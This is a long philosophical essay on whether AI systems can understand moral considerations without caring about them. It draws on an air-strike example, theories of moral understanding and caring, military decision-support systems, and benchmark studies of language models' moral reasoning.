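# Understanding Moral Considerations and Caring About Them: Whether the Distinction Holds for AI Systems

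## The question and the ideas it rests on

Understanding a moral consideration and caring about it seem to be different things. A moral consideration is a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it would kill children. Someone understands the consideration if they grasp why it counts and how much, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. They care about it if they are moved by it. Psychopaths are the usual example of people who understand moral considerations without caring about them, though whether they do is disputable. AI systems now write fluent moral assessments, which raises the same question of whether they understand moral considerations without caring about them.

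Suppose that a system assesses a proposed air strike for a military headquarters. It correctly reports that a school with about forty children stands beside the target and that this weighs heavily against attacking. When asked about variations, it correctly answers that striking at night, when the school is empty, would remove most of the objection, and that there would be no such objection if the school were an empty warehouse. Suppose also that the system does not care about the children's lives. Is anything missing, and if so, what?

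Real strikes can go wrong earlier, because the information behind them is wrong. In February 2026, the United States hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, with the help of an AI targeting system, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* links the error to reports of outdated satellite intelligence. The imagined system has the correct facts and gives them their proper weight, so whatever it lacks must be something else.

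### Three senses of "matters"

The risk that forty children will die is a moral reason against the strike, and it would be one even if nobody at the headquarters had noticed the school.

Some philosophers doubt that anything can matter in this free-standing way. Guy Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* retells Richard Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "mattered" was for, and suggested that to call something important is to express concern about it, so one can always ask whose concern it is. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and his despair passed. Derek Parfit thought this was the wrong response, since Hare could have reminded the guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Kahane takes a bleaker possibility from J. L. Mackie. To say that something matters may be to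 say that it matters independently of anyone's concern, as Parfit thought, while nothing in the world matters in that way, as Hare thought. In that case, nothing matters at all.

The strike example still works under most positions in this dispute. On Hare's account, a person who calls the children's deaths important is expressing their own concern, and they can do so even when discussing a system that lacks that concern. "It matters" and "it matters to the system" therefore remain separate statements. The question disappears only if Mackie's possibility is true, because then neither an indifferent system nor an indifferent general would be overlooking anything. The rest of this discussion assumes that the deaths of children count against a strike.

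A consideration matters *to an agent* when the agent is itself moved by it, and not only as a means to something else. Suppose two staff officers read in a report that a plan would kill children, and both ask for another plan. The first asks because the children would die, so their lives matter to her. The second asks because the deaths would bring an inquiry, which is what matters to him on this occasion. People are also moved by things with no moral weight, such as whether their football team wins. Whether being moved in this sense requires feeling is disputed.

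Finally, things can go well or badly *for* someone. Many philosophers tie this sense of the word to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An infection is bad for a patient in a coma, although nothing matters to the patient at the time. The staff officer may care a great deal whether the children live, although their deaths would not be bad for her. The inference from "nothing can go well or badly for this system" to "nothing can matter to it" may be sound, but it needs an argument, since what matters to an agent is often how things go for somebody else.

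### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move an agent

Philosophers of action have terms for part of the distinction between understanding moral considerations and caring about them. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, and a motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a finance minister and a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax not for that reason but because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

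Motivating and normative reasons can each be present without the other. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) imagines jumping into a canal. His motivating reason comes from a mistaken belief, and nothing in fact favours the jump. If the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not move him because he has not noticed the ice.

The school is a normative reason against the strike. A weightier reason on the other side can usually defeat such a reason, so "weighs heavily against attacking" still leaves the decision open. Some philosophers think certain moral reasons work differently. On a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John McDowell, the fact that an act would take an innocent life may silence competing reasons rather than outweigh them. If so, a system could reach the correct verdict about the school and still be wrong about how the children's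 lives bear on the decision.

Other reasons merely explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is the reason he acts on, and his belief in it is the reason that explains the killing. The assessment system's output always has some explanation of this kind: the data about the school changed certain numbers inside the machine, and those numbers changed the text it produced. An explanation in terms of numbers does not settle whether the school was also a consideration the system *acted on*, just as an explanation in terms of brain cells does not show that the staff officer acted for no reason.

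Even when a person's motivating reason and the normative reason are the same fact, the person can still lack something. Suppose a man runs into a burning house because he can help a trapped child escape, but this moves him only because he expects praise and a reward. He acts on the fact that favours the rescue, but the worth of the child's life, which makes that fact a moral reason, plays no part in moving him. Philosophers disagree about what he lacks. Julia Markovits, and Nomy Arpaly with Timothy Schroeder, think he lacks the right concern, because he does not want to save the child for the child's own sake. Errol Lord and Jessica Isserow, among others, think he lacks a kind of knowledge, such as knowing that the fact is a good reason or knowing how to treat it as one.

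How we diagnose the rescuer affects how we understand the strike. If he lacks concern, a system might also lack it, even if it knows everything there is to know about the school. But if he lacks knowledge, the system's apparent indifference may be a gap in its understanding.

### How a language model learns to write such a report

Language models produce text like the written assessment in the example. To train one, developers split an enormous body of writing into words and fragments of words, and have the model predict each fragment from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the training program calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the fragment that came next. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten, and about 0.1 if it was nine in ten. The program then adjusts the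 model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats the process over trillions of fragments. The next stage is training by reward, in which the model writes answers or attempts tasks and each attempt receives a score. This score is called a reward, but the term does not imply pleasure. It can come from human raters, from another model that stands in for them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. The training program then adjusts the model again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

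Text is full of moral talk, so a model that predicts text well has to learn which facts people cite as objections to which acts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity with a simple linear test, which suggests that prediction alone can produce moral concepts that nobody set out to teach. The paper also warns that these internal representations can be brittle and biased.

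So the sentence about the school could have more than one cause. Perhaps sentences like it tend to follow descriptions like that one, or raters preferred answers that mentioned children. Training might also have led the system to give human lives a stable weight that affects what it does even when nobody has asked for its moral opinion. We cannot tell which of these happened from knowing the training method.

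### Autonomous weapons and decision support

How a military uses the assessment depends on the system's role. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions, and a person gives the order. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon is almost the same, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that it is based on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the technology is. There is no agreed international definition.

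Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting the particular target is what separates the two. People can settle in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that does not establish that the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher. The Israeli-made Harpy, already in service, circles over an area, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals and dives on a match. It selects the individual radar from the kinds its designers and operators decided it may attack.

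Nobody would say the Harpy understands schools. But the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and, as Sari notes, judging this requires knowing the target's surroundings. If a weapon finds its own target after launch, it may be the only thing able to detect a school near the target. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make such value-laden judgements. A weapon could instead abort its attack whenever civilians might be at risk, but this would make it less useful militarily.

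Decision-support systems have a wider range of uses. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes them nominating and ranking targets, helping to choose munitions and assessing damage afterwards. It also explains that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas a support system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. The two kinds of system can be hard to distinguish in practice. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same assessment can be advice to the operator in manual mode and the last step before a launch in automatic mode.

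### Four ways the distinction could fail

The strike example assumes that a system could understand what counts against the attack without caring at all about the children's lives. This assumption could be wrong, or at least useless, in four ways.

1. Understanding may require mattering.
2. Mattering may be nothing more than the way understanding guides action.
3. Neither notion may apply to machines.
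4. No evidence could tell the cases apart.

If understanding a moral consideration requires caring about it, the example describes something impossible. On this view, a system that doesn't care about the children has not grasped why their deaths matter. It has only learnt which words go with which facts, as someone might learn to grade wine from a chemical analysis without tasting any. Anyone who holds this view has to say what is defective in the understanding of a person who explains a moral point perfectly but doesn't care about it.

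On another view, mattering is just understanding that guides action. This is a functional account, which defines a mental state by what it does in the system, not by how it feels or what it is made of. If the fact about the school reliably leads the system to hold back, search for another plan and raise the alarm unasked, even under pressure to approve the strike, then the children's lives matter to it, and nothing more is required. The rescuer who wants a reward is a difficulty for this account because he too runs into the fire. The account has to describe how understanding guides action in enough detail to distinguish him from someone who wants the child to live. There is no gap between understanding and mattering on either this view or the view that understanding requires mattering, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about a well-behaved machine that feels nothing.

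It may also be that neither "understanding" nor "caring" applies to AI systems. A road map that marks a school in the right place does not understand that children are there, but it would be odd to accuse it of not caring about them. The philosopher Martin Peterson takes a position of this kind in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*. He says that AI can produce the same decisions as people, "but the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways", and that AI cannot be a moral agent that understands right and wrong. The political theorist Elke Schwarz likewise told Al Jazeera that a computational system has no concept of what a human life means. The main question is which part of the history behind human decisions is supposed to be indispensable. It could be free will, a body that can suffer or a childhood among other people, and each requirement would rule out different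 machines.

The last possibility concerns evidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets out an argument made by Haas and colleagues the same year, which distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). Tests that look only at outputs face what they call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments beneath it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise denies that good answers in moral scenarios show either understanding or concern. Haas and her colleagues propose a programme of better tests, but these are tests of competence. A system might pass them all, identifying and weighing the right considerations every time, without showing whether any of those considerations mattered to it.

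### Why it bears on decisions to kill

Much of the case for using machines in targeting is about results. According to a 2020 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, supporters argue that such systems are typically more precise than people and free of the anger, revenge and frustration that give rise to war crimes. On that argument, a system that cares about nothing might be safer for the children than a furious soldier who would care about them when calm.

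But indifference could also affect the results. An officer who cares about the children has a motive to look for a second school missing from the database, and to object when an order doesn't take the children into account. Whether an indifferent system would do the same depends on what else drives it, and a good record in familiar cases may not reveal that. The call for tests of competence rests on a similar idea. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

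Even if the results were excellent, people whom a strike may kill are perhaps owed a decision by someone who cares whether they die. If caring is only a matter of how understanding guides action, a sufficiently well-built weapon could meet that demand. If neither understanding nor caring applies to machines, no weapon could, and any caring would have to come from the people who design the weapon, launch it or call it off.

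With decision support, a commander can read the report about the school and supply the concern that the system lacks. But how the commander should treat the report still depends on whether moral considerations must matter to a system for it to understand them. If they must, the system that produced the words "weighs heavily against attacking" does not see why the children count, and the commander has reason to treat those words as an instrument reading rather than moral advice. If no evidence could distinguish systems that understand from those that don't, governments will have to write their rules without knowing which kind they are permitting. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), states agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons.

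## What it takes to understand a moral consideration, and how far AI models do

The system in the strike example explained why the school counted against the attack and gave sensible answers when the details changed. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on what moral understanding is. An influential account by the philosopher Alison Hills defines it by what a person can do with moral explanations.

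### Hills's account

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to suspect that eating it raises moral problems. She asks a friend rather than thinking the matter through, and the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is reliable and right, Eleanor now knows this, much as most people know the date of a battle. But she can't say why it is wrong, and she doesn't know whether the same goes for eating oysters or a deer hit by a car.

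According to Hills, Eleanor lacks a set of abilities. Suppose that an act is wrong and that a certain fact makes it wrong. Someone who understands why it is wrong can, at least to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of why the act is wrong
- explain it in their own words
- conclude from the fact that the act is wrong
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, where the facts are a little different
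- work back from the verdict to the fact that explains it
- work back in the same way in a similar case.

Understanding a moral consideration means being able to follow, give and apply moral explanations. This understanding comes in degrees, and it requires truth, so nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong.

In the strike example, the system would follow an explanation if it took in a reason it had not worked out itself. Suppose it has said that striking at night would remove most of the objection, and a legal adviser then adds that local families shelter in the school at night. If the system follows her point, it withdraws its answer. To give an explanation, it has to put the reason in words that suit the person asking, and stand by that reason when the question is asked in a different way.

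Applying an explanation is harder. The next target might be beside a bus depot that no map marks as a school, but where pupils change buses at three o'clock. A system that understands that the children's presence is what matters will raise this objection to a strike at three but not to one at midnight. It should also give the objection roughly the right weight. Four children are a weaker reason against a strike than forty. Forty children count just as much when the target is a launcher about to fire on a city as when it is an empty truck, although the launcher gives the commander a stronger reason to strike.

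### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Amber Riaz, in *Moral Understanding and Knowledge* (2015), argues that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. On this view, Eleanor could not explain why eating meat was wrong because she knew only *that* it was wrong. If her friend had added that farming causes animals great suffering, Eleanor would have understood a little, and she would have understood more if she had also learned which animals suffer and how much.

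Hills thinks that Eleanor could know why and still not understand. She could take the explanation on trust, just as she took the verdict, and still not know what to conclude about oysters. Her friend could tell her about oysters too, but there will always be another case that the friend hasn't covered. Eleanor has to be able to get from a fact to a conclusion herself, and learning more facts can't give her that ability. *Understanding Why* (2016) therefore treats understanding as a kind of know-how.

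Hills also argues that someone can have moral understanding even when luck prevents them from having knowledge. She imagines a school that receives a batch of wildly inaccurate history books. By chance, one pupil gets the only accurate copy, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. The pupil could so easily have been given an inaccurate book that she arguably doesn't know that Stalin was evil, but she seems to understand why he was. Riaz denies that understanding is any less vulnerable to luck than knowledge is.

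Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that Hills's list is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and skill with explanations is only part of that. A nurse might see at once that a colleague is humiliating a patient without being able to say how she can tell. The nurse would do badly on the parts of Hills's list that involve explaining, although she clearly understands something about humiliation. Sliwa also thinks first-hand experience contributes to moral understanding in a way Hills's account leaves out.

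On any of these views, new cases are a good test of whether a machine understands, but the views differ over what passing would show. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, a system that passes must also be capable of knowing things to count as understanding, and some critics deny that machines are. Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities seems to require less. This report's definition is close to hers.

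### Three people who test the definition

A cadet has memorised the rules of engagement and can recite that attacking a school is wrong because of the civilians inside. When asked whether the rule covers a school that the enemy has emptied and filled with ammunition, he recites it again. He knows the rule and can repeat the explanation, but he can't put the explanation in his own words or apply it. Hills's account correctly implies that he barely understands why attacking a school is wrong, if he understands it at all.

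An anthropologist who has lived among aliens for twenty years is a harder case. The aliens forbid whistling near a nest because they believe it injures the unhatched. She can explain their rules as well as any native, and can predict what the elders will decide about humming. If whistling harms nobody, she understands why the aliens *call* it wrong, but there is no wrongness for her to understand. Now suppose the aliens are right about something, such as not killing the young, and the anthropologist comes from a people with no morality. Her explanations are then correct, but she still offers them as reports about the aliens. The abilities Hills describes include concluding that an act *is* wrong, and the anthropologist has only concluded what others will say about it.

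The difference can show when the community makes a mistake. If the elders arbitrarily allow the killing of young from across the river, someone who understands why killing the young is wrong can see that the exception is unjustified. The anthropologist, if she is good at her job, predicts the exception. A language model could easily end up in her position, because its training rewards it for predicting human text and pleasing human raters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) makes a similar point about mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not count as good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

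Some people are born unable to feel pain. A woman with this condition can learn from others why it is wrong to burn someone, explain why, and work out that an anaesthetic removes part of the objection to a painful operation. On Hills's account, she understands why causing pain is wrong. She may be worse than other people at judging how bad an unfamiliar pain is, in which case her lack of experience limits how well she can apply what she knows. If she judges such cases as well as anyone, it is hard to say what her understanding lacks, although Sliwa's emphasis on experience suggests that it lacks something. She can still reason from her own fear and grief, whereas a system that feels nothing has no bad experiences to reason from.

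### Performance and competence

The anthropologist shows why correct answers are weak evidence of understanding. Julia Haas and her colleagues focus on this problem in a February 2026 article in *Nature*. They start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB, "You can perform well but not understand." The article describes several obstacles to inferring competence from performance and suggests tests for most of them.

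Models' training data already includes the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so a good answer may just copy someone else's reasoning. Haas and her colleagues propose using questions that can't have been in the training data. One example is a case of artificial insemination in which the roles of father and half-brother overlap.

Models' answers can also change with how a question is asked. Researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief answer in their own words. Tests should therefore repeat each scenario in many wordings and formats.

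Another difficulty is that the moral importance of one fact often depends on other facts. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Testers should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant facts and see whether the answer changes only when it should. In the strike example, they might change the number of children and then the colour of the school's roof.

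The last obstacle is pluralism. UAB describes it as variation in morality across cultures and domains, and reports a suggestion for a global effort to develop culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* locates it in the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without having a stable one of their own. These problems are connected, because a model that gives different advice in two countries may be responding to a real difference between them or may have no view, and the advice could be the same in both cases.

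Many existing tests don't address these problems. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human verdicts, a test that even the anthropologist could pass. More recent work also examines models' reasoning.

### Giving explanations

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest such test, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59%, a person needs advice, for example about whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI system has to decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in total, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each criterion is something that good reasoning about the case would include or avoid, weighted from +3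 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

The basic score is the share of the total weight that a piece of reasoning earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. Suppose the list for the strike had three criteria: notes that children may be in the school (+3), considers attacking at another hour (+2) and recommends an unlawful attack (−3). A report that mentions the children, ignores the timing and recommends nothing unlawful earns 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, determines whether each criterion is met. In a sample checked by human graders, its decisions matched theirs reasonably well.

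Fourteen models from 2025 took the test, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the models' "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its answer. On average, the traces satisfied:

- 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice
- 53.6% of those about reasoning clearly
- 52.7% of those about identifying the relevant considerations
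- 50.1% of those about giving practical help
- 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on weighing, at 26.9%, and the larger of two Qwen3 models scored highest, at 65.1%. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that players who rely too much on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and lose more games. A model's results on mathematics, programming and general reasoning tests did not predict how well it did.

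These low figures don't distinguish between considerations a model failed to identify and ones it left out as not worth mentioning. For closed models such as Gemini, the graders also saw only a summary of the reasoning. Chiu and colleagues had two groups of human experts write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, about 500 words each, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so even a good human answer misses many of the points on the list. The similar averages also indicate that the criteria did not favour either conclusion.

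Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test did not show what the models could do. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models had written the analyses. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists. The table compares the results for 100 dilemmas with the scores of the same models' ordinary written answers.

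| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list (%) | Score of the model's written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the lists of eleven models had 5,748 such points, compared with 2,542 that only the philosophers had. But most of the models' extra points were advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were about even on harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this advice may not count as moral considerations.

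They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions called for. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and 44% of the criteria changed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The results for the small models make this less impressive. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, but its lists covered 81% of the philosophers' points, and Mistral 7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models this weak can produce the lists, listing considerations may take little more than familiarity with how people write about ethics. The written answers separate strong and weak models much better, perhaps because the writer has to select considerations and connect them. More general criteria are also easier to meet. After the criteria were rewritten, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than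 three points behind the best.

Together, MoReBench and the reply show that current models can name most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant, if someone asks for them. They don't show that models are bad at moral explanation, or that models understand what they explain. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given, or whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

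Neither study tests whether a model can work back from a verdict to the reason for it, an ability also on Hills's list. Philosophers call this abductive inference. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have overlooked the role of abductive inference in moral judgement, and introduces AMAeval, a benchmark that tests explicit chains of moral reasoning.

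### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

When a system is told that "a school with about forty children stands beside the target", someone has already done much of the moral task by picking out the school from the roads, roofs and parked cars around it. Kilov and colleagues call such descriptions "pre-highlighted". The writer keeps only the details that matter, describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and usually ends by asking what the person should do.

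To find out how much this helps, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In the first, the models and members of the public analysed 12 published moral scenarios. They identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, drew a conclusion and listed what other information would help. Then 590 other people judged which of two answers was better on each of these five points.

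From these choices the researchers estimated a number, β, for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that raters prefer the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^−β), so a β of zero means a 50% chance. GPT-4o's β for identifying relevant features was 0.33, or about a 58% chance. Four of the six models beat the human answers on that criterion, and none did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five criteria.

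The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that left out the loaded language and included irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 41% chance of beating the human answer, Gemini 1.5 Flash about 45% and DeepSeek V3 about 47%. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

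The experiment used only twelve scenarios, all about dealings between individuals. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than the average person's. Academic philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public, which might mean that they have no special skill or that lay raters don't recognise it. The 2026 version of *Discerning What Matters* reports that, on average, about 73% of raters agreed on which answer was better. It also discloses that GPT-4o rewrote the new scenarios, which may have helped it analyse them.

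Factors other than the quality of the reasoning can also sway raters. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people judged justifications for moral choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. They guessed right less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. Features such as length also affected their agreement.

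*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion as the second experiment. It compared general-purpose models with smaller ones trained specifically to label the moral themes in a text, such as loyalty or sanctity. The general-purpose models missed many more themes and needed explicit instructions to look for more of them.

Models may since have overcome this weakness, at least for written cases. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a later and much larger test. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, ranging from intimate relationships to public life, and kept the best 1,000. They asked models to identify the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with added distractions, such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat transcript. The models picked out largely the same features both times. Lazar concludes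 that noticing moral features in short texts "basically seems solved". He allows that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly.

This test compares a model's answers with and without noise, so a model that missed the same important fact both times would pass. It is good evidence that noise no longer confuses the models, but weaker evidence that they identify every important fact.

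Noticing morally relevant facts falls partly outside Hills's definition, because the abilities she lists concern what people can do with facts they already have. Kilov and colleagues treat noticing as a prerequisite for moral skill, and the example of the nurse who spots a humiliation shows why. A system might reason perfectly about every school mentioned in a report and still overlook one in a satellite image. Lazar admits that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the noticing, and his group has labelled 190 video clips to test models on less tidy material. In an earlier video test, models performed far worse than humans. Lazar criticises that test for relying on multiple-choice questions, many of which he considers ambiguous, but his own test has no human results for comparison.

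### Holding steady when the wording changes

A person who understands why the school matters won't change their verdict because somebody renumbered the options on a form. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that changing only the labels on the possible answers could alter the models' apparent moral preferences. The models were old ones, such as Llama 2.

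In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less closely, though the size of the drop varied by model. This suggests that some of the earlier agreement depended on familiar wording, although agreement with the public isn't the same as understanding. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

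Shaw's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lazar's finding that distractions make little difference, because Lazar's group looked at which features the models identified, while Shaw and colleagues looked at the models' judgements. A model could list the same considerations every time and still weigh them differently after reading something sad. Such a model could give the explanation without being able to apply it reliably.

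Lazar's group has also tested whether models give considerations a consistent weight. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, increasing a quantity in steps. To use the strike example, one version might be that a strike is called off and five children live, and the next versions would save ten children, then twenty. The model chose repeatedly between each version and some unrelated statement. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose the statement more often as the number rises. On a measure of how far models did this, the best scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had only learnt to predict text. Even the best models were sometimes less likely to choose a better version of a statement than a worse one, although they could put the seven versions in the right order about 97% of the time.

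### The view that models understand nothing

Some people think all this testing is beside the point because language models don't understand anything. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) introduce the benchmark in *MoReBench*, an article for Scale AI, by stating that models "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". They give this as the reason for testing, not as a finding. If they are right, no model can understand a moral consideration without caring about it, because no model understands one at all.

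The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* retells. Two people are stranded and exchange messages. A very intelligent octopus listens in until it can predict what each will say next, and then takes the place of one of them. It keeps up a plausible conversation for a while, but fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to things it has never observed. It has learnt how words follow one another without learning what they are about. On this argument, a language model that writes "forty children" has learnt which words go with those words but hasn't learnt anything about children.

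There are two main replies. One is that the argument assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to and the intentions of speakers. On other theories, a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words or from the inferences it supports. For instance, classifying something as a dog means being able to infer that it is an animal. A model might well learn meanings of that kind from text, although the review expresses doubt that the inference-based theory fits how models work.

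The other reply is that predicting text can teach a model about what the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed too, which suggests the model was using it. According to the review, finding information inside a model doesn't generally show that the model uses it properly, and such findings don't establish human-like understanding. But the Othello result does show that learning to predict a sequence can involve more than learning which symbols tend to follow which.

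What the octopus argument proves about moral understanding depends on what it is meant to rule out. If it is used to predict that models will fail in unfamiliar cases, the prediction can be tested, and later results support it less than earlier ones did. Several models in 2025 struggled when nobody pointed out the relevant facts. The later models in Lazar's test did not, but they had trouble weighing considerations and handling reworded cases, so the prediction may still be partly right.

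Someone might instead argue that these abilities are never enough, however good they become, because the model has no contact with the things it writes about. This argument rejects Hills's account, and anyone who makes it has to explain why people can understand things they have never encountered. The woman who has never felt pain has learnt about it from others, and she seems to understand why torture is wrong. She may be able to do this only because other things have gone badly for her. But then the objection is that machines lack experience, or perhaps concern, and not that they learnt from text. The claim that understanding itself requires caring needs a separate argument.

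Experts who have studied the same models disagree about how far those models understand moral considerations. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it. Lazar thinks that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. They disagree partly because they are assessing different things. May asks whether the right considerations produce a model's answers, while Lazar mostly judges the quality of the reasoning the model writes. Lazar also separates recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the former.

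By Hills's definition, the best models tested so far seem to understand many moral considerations fairly well. They are good at giving explanations and probably at noticing what matters in a short text, but less reliable at giving a consideration the same weight across cases. None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can follow someone else's explanation and correct its own view, as the system at the headquarters would have to do when the legal adviser mentioned the families sheltering in the school. Developers have also released stronger models since most of this testing was done. Unless understanding requires experience or concern, a system could understand quite well why the school counts against the strike, but that would not settle whether the children's lives matter to it.

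## What it is for a consideration to matter to an agent

A commuter reads that an air strike has killed children, feels a pang and turns to the sports pages. He doesn't seem to care much about those children. A staff officer who asks for another plan because children would die seems to care more, even if she feels very little as she asks. Some philosophers explain this difference by the will, others by the emotions or by how people deliberate, and a machine might count as caring on one of these accounts but not on another.

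### Caring as commitment

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues that someone who cares about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it. She regards it as a lapse if she neglects the desire, and she takes steps to revive it if it fades. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb doesn't care about doing so in this sense, because he is happy to act on the desire but wouldn't mind if it vanished.

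Caring about something, in Frankfurt's sense, requires the ability to step back from one's desires, endorse some and reject others. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt denies that the desire gives the father even a weak reason to shoot. It only gives him the problem of what to do about having it. If he rejects the desire and it overpowers him anyway, he acts against his will. According to Frankfurt, small children and other animals follow whichever impulse is strongest, so they cannot care about anything in this sense.

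Frankfurt also separates caring from moral knowledge. Someone who knew exactly what morality commands would still have to settle how much to care about obeying it. Frankfurt points out that people react differently to wrongdoers and to fools, which would be odd if wrongdoing were only bad reasoning.

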